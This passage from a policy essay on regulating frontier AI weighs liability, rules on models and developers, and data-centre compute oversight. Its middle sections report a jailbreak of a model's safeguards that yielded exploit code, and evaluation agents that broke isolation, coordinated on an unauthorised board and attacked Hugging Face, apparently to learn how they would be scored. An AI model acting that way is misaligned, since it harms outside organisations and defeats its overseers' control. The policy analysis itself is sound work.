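For ordinary harm, most of this favours liability. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Whatever the courts decide, the parents knew which company to sue and had their son's conversations with the chatbot as evidence, and OpenAI could afford to pay. Liability works less well for small harms spread over many people, because a user who loses $50 to a chatbot's mistake won't hire a lawyer.

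The risk of catastrophic harm is a reason to regulate models rather than rely on liability alone, chiefly because no company could pay for the damage. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and its developer could pay at most $20 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $20 million. A precaution that halves the risk would be worth $500 million a year to the public but only $10 million to the developer. If it cost $100 million a year, a developer considering only its liability would not take it.

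Shavell's first consideration, who knows more about the risk, is less clear for catastrophes. Developers understand their models better than officials do, so a rule that prescribes particular safeguards could easily require the wrong ones. But developers don't know what foreign intelligence services are planning, and can't read classified research on weapons. This supports rules under which developers design the safeguards and the government tests them against threats it knows about.

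Shavell concluded that rules and lawsuits usually work best together, and that a company that follows the rules should still be open to lawsuits because rules can't cover every danger. By contrast, an early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage if state-approved private bodies had certified their models. Developers would have had a strong reason to volunteer for outside review, but they would also have chosen and paid the certifiers, and an injured person could have lost a case because a certifier was lenient.

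The EU is widening liability for ordinary harm. Its new rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a person injured by defective software doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### The case for leaving construction alone

A data centre doesn't by itself help anyone make a weapon, and the same building can serve a weather forecaster or a developer that ignores its own test results. Regulators can treat the two differently through rules on models, but not easily through moratoria or site conditions. Output regulation also doesn't delay construction.

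Output regulation also reaches models trained elsewhere. The United Kingdom can't attach conditions to a permit in Texas, but it could regulate a model trained there that British customers use. Companies may respond by withholding their models, as Meta did with some of its models in the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. Governments of large markets can take that risk more easily than those of small ones, but no government can use regulation to prevent harm from a model that criminals in its country download from abroad.

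The strongest objection is that regulators who ignore construction may know little about a developer when a dangerous model appears. By then, the developer will have spent billions and will want to start earning. American officials faced this problem twice in June 2026.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners, who used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. On 12 June, Anthropic switched off both versions for every customer.

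The Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter that day requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

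The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker ones, including a rival's and a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government hasn't published its own analysis.

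The department's legal authority looks weak. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military intelligence users from countries including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

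Neither provision establishes that using a model counts as exporting it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Fable users get answers to their questions but never see the weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access alone isn't a release. The department could reply that a foreign company might ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. But its rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

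One company sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate reason for a court to decide.

To get there, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests. The company also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with official testers, and supply computing power for their research. A government might seek terms like these in a data-centre agreement. Officials obtained them in 18 days without offering land or electricity, because they were holding back the company's newest product. But the terms are Anthropic's own commitments, made under a threat that a court might not uphold a second time.

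*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. No American statute required such approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none needed to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to major policy being made through private letters to single companies (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

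### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 that same month. Two White House offices, one that handles cybersecurity and one that handles science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The source said officials were worried because GPT-5.6 had cyber capabilities like those of Mythos.

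On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were participating. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that Altman did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", which fits Axios' account.

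No official seems to have cited a law that required OpenAI to comply. The closest thing to a legal basis was the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump had signed on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The National Security Agency would decide which models had cyber capabilities advanced enough to qualify. The scheme didn't yet exist in June, because the agencies had until August to design it. The order also expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of model releases.

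OpenAI therefore received only a request, but refusing would have been hard two weeks after the order against Fable 5. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they skipped the voluntary route. Fear may not fully explain why OpenAI agreed, since it had been working with officials before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

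The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the government's technical capabilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Neither side has published a list of the changes, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay made the model safer. Still, the episode suggests that a short review can work when the developer cooperates.

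### Agents that escaped during testing

Two days after that release, AI agents in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps.) No review of OpenAI's customers would have caught the attack, which took place between 11 and 13 July, because the agents were part of the company's own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably been responsible.

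METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the evaluation would be scored.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations since April during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package written by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter in September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

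The laws on models are poorly suited to these events. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, and an accidental break-in could arguably fall into either category. Models already on sale are easier to cover.

SB 53 was in force and does deal with internal use, but its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A company could argue that the Hugging Face attack met neither definition, even though hundreds of agents had attacked another business.

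Liability works better here because Hugging Face was an identifiable victim with measurable losses, and OpenAI could pay them. But for at least a few days, the public didn't know whose agents had carried out the attack. A victim whose attacker never investigates, or never admits what it finds, has nobody to sue. Criminal law helps less, because the main American hacking statute punishes intentional access, and prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI intended the attack.

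### Regulating the developer as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed an approach that would cover such events. They argued that rules should apply to the company that develops frontier models instead of to each model or use. The rules might cover a company that spends, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They could then govern how it trains and tests models, protects their weights and uses its systems internally, whether or not it plans to sell them.

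A threshold based on training computation is also becoming less reliable. Developers now make large improvements to models after the main training run, including by letting them compute for longer when they answer. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can therefore be more capable than an older one trained with more. A company's spending is easier to measure, and the company would find it harder to stay under a spending limit without falling behind competitors.

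SB 53's heavier duties already depend on the developer's revenue as well as on a model's size. But a rich laboratory that sold nothing would escape them, however dangerous its research. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, though the law would have to count a company and its subsidiaries together. The test would still miss a small team that modified a downloaded model for a few million dollars, so rules on particular uses would have to cover that team.

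To address incidents like the one in July, a rule could require developers to isolate their evaluations from the internet, keep records of what their agents do, and report any breakout within days. These duties would apply to every model, including unfinished ones. The White House Accord contains only a promise to monitor models during training.

Such rules are harder to police than rules about products. Millions of customers can notice when a released model misbehaves, but a company's staff may be the only people who see a failed internal test. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the target, but it couldn't have seen the agents' message board, which might have given earlier warning. A regulator would need employees willing to report what they saw, inspectors with access, or evidence such as records of what the data centre's chips were doing.

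## Data centres as points of inspection and enforcement

Companies that run data centres already keep many of the records a regulator would want, if only because they need to know which customer used which chips to bill for them. A government can demand those records by law and send inspectors to the site, even if it neither owns the building nor set conditions when the company built it.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

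*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other two inputs to an AI model. Data and algorithms are information, so once they leak, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and whoever holds one can stop others from using it. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Officials can count chips and calculate how much work they can do. Few companies can make them, and TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

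A regulator that can count a developer's chips can check what the developer reports. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. In 90 days they can perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A single declared training run of 10²⁶ operations would account for only 13 percent of that total, and the regulator could ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The developer might truthfully answer that they were serving customers, and the operator's records could help to confirm it.

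Sastry and colleagues expected governments to regulate the use of models as well. But they argued that rules on use come too late for the worst dangers, because a thief could run a copy of a finished model almost anywhere with only a few chips. Training a frontier model is much harder to conceal.

Part of the case for regulating AI through data centres has become more convincing since 2024. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres of around 100 megawatts or more in 2023. Abilene alone is planned for 1,200 megawatts, and outsiders such as Epoch AI can estimate how many chips it holds. But chip design has become less concentrated. Nvidia once had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports a JPMorgan finding that Nvidia's share of leading developers'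 future computing agreements has fallen to 39 percent, from more than 80 percent in 2023–2025. Market share and share of future agreements are different measures, but a regulator that wanted to track chips would now need help from several designers.

The biggest change is in American policy. In 2024 the US government was preparing to collect safety information about models that American companies trained in the United States. By late 2026 its efforts to control computing power were mostly aimed at keeping it from China.

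### Reporting large training runs and clusters

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to find out who was training the largest models and who had the chips to do it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September.

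The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposes that a company email the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) each quarter if it is using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, acquiring a cluster that can perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then ask how the company protected its training runs and model weights, who held the weights, and what its safety tests had found. The company would have 30 days to answer, and BIS would keep the answers confidential.

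The paperwork would have been light. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies met the thresholds and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

Asking for plans as well as past activity was important because a developer could start and finish a run between two quarterly reports. A cluster just above the threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed.

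The rule would have let officials learn of a dangerous model but given them no power to stop it. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports from companies and inspect their "premises or property" to carry out the act. Private ownership does not exempt a company from that power, but the company could argue in court that an inspection for general AI safety had too little to do with national defence.

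President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and BIS appears never to have finalised the rule. A later president could revive the rule without a new law, as long as Congress has kept renewing the Defense Production Act. For now, the main reporting duties come from EU, Californian and New York laws on models. These duties apply only when a developer trains a model, so a developer can build a very large new cluster without reporting it under any of these laws.

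The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom rely on developers to report their computing figures honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that none of the three has an independent technical way to verify those figures.

### What cloud operators can see and do

A data-centre operator could provide some of that verification. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares operators to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and help stop illegal payments. An operator could likewise check who its customers are, record how much computing power they use, verify what they tell the regulator and cut off those who break the rules. It could also help protect their models against theft.

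Without reading a customer's files, a data centre operator knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and can measure how hard the chips and the network are working. From this it can probably distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate the computation involved. It can't tell what data the customer used, or whether a safety test took place, without access to the customer's code and data.

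Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Such software could still raise many false alarms, because most jobs in a data centre aren't training runs. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs were training runs, and the software were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it would find 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Looking only at customers who rent tens of thousands of chips would remove most of the false alarms. Disguised training is a harder problem, because researchers haven't systematically tested such software against customers who try to hide what they are doing. A customer could also split a training run among several operators, none of which would see the whole run.

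Operators can cut off a customer with little technical difficulty, and already do so for commercial reasons, but they have little incentive to cut off a large developer. Oracle, for example, needs OpenAI's rent to repay its Stargate debt. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators decide when to restrict access and operators only carry out the decision. Google and Meta run data centres for their own models, so they would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover this internal use too.

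American presidents of both parties have tried to make cloud companies identify foreign customers. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, and Biden's 2023 order extended it to foreign resellers, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The department published a proposal in January 2024. According to Blank Rome, another law firm, the proposed rule would require cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check foreign customers' identities and to tell the department if they knew that a foreigner was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then restrict or ban access for particular people or countries.

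AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final rule since. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for such checks.)

A narrower duty took effect on 19 November 2026. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the Commerce Department now requires a licence for some chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. An operator may also need a licence before it starts serving such a company with chips it already has. The operator therefore has to find out where a customer is headquartered, and the department decides whether the work can go ahead.

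The department's authority over the rental itself is less clear. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that under current law BIS cannot require a licence to use American chips remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would give it that power. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, but the Senate had not passed it by late November. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS supports the idea but thinks the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

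NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia has started to enforce its own rule against selling to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A buyer could still rent 49 percent of its chips to them, and a large operator might get around the limit by moving its Chinese business into a separate company.

All these measures concern foreign customers or foreign data centres, so none requires an operator in Texas to tell the government what an American developer is training there. Heim and colleagues wanted record-keeping to cover domestic customers developing frontier AI as well.

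### Chips for those who join a regulatory scheme

A government could also make access to advanced chips depend on accepting regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how this might develop. A developer would notify the government of a planned frontier training run and, later, submit a risk assessment for approval. Data centres would send usage reports to auditors, who could compare them with what inspectors found on site. A developer that refused to take part wouldn't be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

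An auditor can check usage by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing.

Belfield would extend the scheme to whole countries. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would certify national rules for frontier AI, and countries without a certificate couldn't import the most advanced chips. He argues that suppliers could enforce this import ban more easily than nuclear controls. The controlled nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

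Making chip purchases conditional on compliance would give governments more lasting leverage than a building permit. A company needs the permit only once, but it has to replace its chips about every four years, so the government could check compliance before each replacement. Moving to another country wouldn't let the company avoid these checks if it still needed chips from the same suppliers and the suppliers' governments applied the same condition there.

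No government has adopted such a scheme for AI safety. The Biden administration came closest in January 2025, when it issued a rule that capped chip imports for most countries but allowed approved operators more if they met security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply. PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for advanced chip exports worldwide. The US government can still use its existing licence rules and bargain with individual buyers, as it has in the Gulf.

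Congress may soon tighten chip export rules. In December 2026 congressional leaders and committee chairs agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that under these measures any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. As introduced, one of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block certain sales to China. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

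As described, these bills deal with where chips go, not how their owners test models. An American developer also needs no export licence to install chips in Texas, so the biggest buyers would face no condition. Belfield's scheme would need a new domestic law to cover them.

### American operators in other countries

The US government may also be able to exert authority over data centres abroad through the American companies that run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimates how often this applies. In 2024 its researchers searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool and then checking the sources by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They recorded who operated each project and weighted the results by investment, because few projects disclose their computing capacity.

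| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The first two columns differ because American companies run a small number of very expensive sites. The true American share of investment could be from 48 percent, if American companies run none of the projects with unknown operators, to 84 percent, if they run all of them.

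The researchers conclude that operators give the United States a way to influence AI computing after the chips have left the country, when export licences are of little use. They combine their figure with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's data-centre capacity is on American soil, and calculate that American law could have a claim on about 76 percent of the total. The host country also has a claim on sites abroad, so an American claim there does not amount to control.

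A host government that pays for a data centre on its own soil to gain independence may still depend on a foreign operator, which could have to follow orders from the operator's home government. A country that wants to avoid this needs a domestic operator as well as a domestic building, but that may mean a slower or less capable data centre.

The percentages are rough. Information about Chinese projects is scarce, and the search was specifically for "sovereign" computing, so it probably missed many ordinary commercial data centres. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom. The second conclusion is more reliable than the percentages because it depends only on finding enough examples of foreign operators running local sites.

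### Controls built into the hardware

Governments might eventually verify some of this through the chips themselves. Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working.

| Readiness | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Operators' records, power monitoring, on-site inspections, refusing service, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
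| Needs research and development | Secure counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only after several parties approve it |

Location checks are the most promising of the newer ideas. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. It would help officials find smuggled chips, but it couldn't reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

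Counting operations on the chip would be more useful for enforcing limits on training. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat. According to an estimate Ansari cites, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and enough of the new chips would take another four years to reach data centres. If work began now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

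Most of the least mature mechanisms are the ones an international treaty would need because rival governments won't take each other's records on trust. Ansari argues that hardware that can be tampered with would still be good enough if cheating cost a company more than complying, and if a government that altered its chips left traces for inspectors to find. The maturity ratings rely on published research, so they may understate chipmakers' progress.

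### Cheaper training and small models

All thresholds based on computing power lose accuracy as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ within four years, which is below even the European threshold. Developers also keep making their largest training runs bigger, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Regulators can raise the threshold to spare those models, but they would then miss more of the dangerous models that need less computing.

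How useful it is to inspect and control large data centres depends on the type of danger. If the main worry is whatever the most capable model can do, they will remain the right place to inspect for as long as the best models need the most computing. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, smaller and smaller data centres will be able to produce models that have it, and controls on large ones will only delay this.

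Some specialised models are already far below the thresholds. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the limit in the BIS proposal. Changing an existing model can take even less computing power. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features from a Meta model with one chip and $200.

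Developers may also become less dependent on single large sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are much bigger, and it isn't clear whether this method can work at their scale.

### Harm that occurs when models run

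Watching for large training runs doesn't help much with harm that occurs after training. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation. A data centre operator that monitored only power and network use would probably have seen nothing unusual. To notice the attack, it would have needed to examine what the agents were sending, which is much more intrusive for the customer.

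A regulator that looks only at training would also miss the improvements developers make afterwards. Operators' records show how much computing a customer uses to run models, but a million harmless conversations may use more computing than a single serious cyberattack.

Once someone has identified a dangerous model, operators can switch it off in their own data centres. That would matter most for a model running thousands of copies at once, but it wouldn't affect copies downloaded and run elsewhere.

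### Abuse and capture

Governments could also misuse control over computing. Cloud records can expose trade secrets and the private affairs of innocent people, and a central register of chips and training runs would be an obvious target for spies. Remote off-switches are riskier still, because a hacker who took one over could disable a hospital's systems, and a government could use one to silence an opponent. The order against Fable 5 showed how quickly officials can cut off a model's users, even on doubtful legal authority.

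As with security standards for data centres, large companies may press for thresholds or licences that smaller competitors can't meet.

Other countries would have good reason to object if Washington could remotely disable chips on their territory. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants with the consent of the host governments, and it can't switch the plants off. Countries that feared an American off-switch would look for other suppliers, and over time this could break up the concentrated supply chain that makes chip controls possible. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict limits speed up a rival's efforts to make its own chips.

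Sastry and colleagues recommend covering only industrial-scale computing, collecting as little private information as possible and reviewing the controls regularly. They would reserve controls that act before harm occurs for risks serious enough to justify them. Requiring several independent bodies to approve a large training run would make it harder for a reckless developer to go ahead alone, but would also give each body a veto it could abuse. Reporting and inspection are safer places to start than shutdowns, because errors in a report can be corrected, but a shutdown ordered by mistake may cut off thousands of customers before anyone can appeal.
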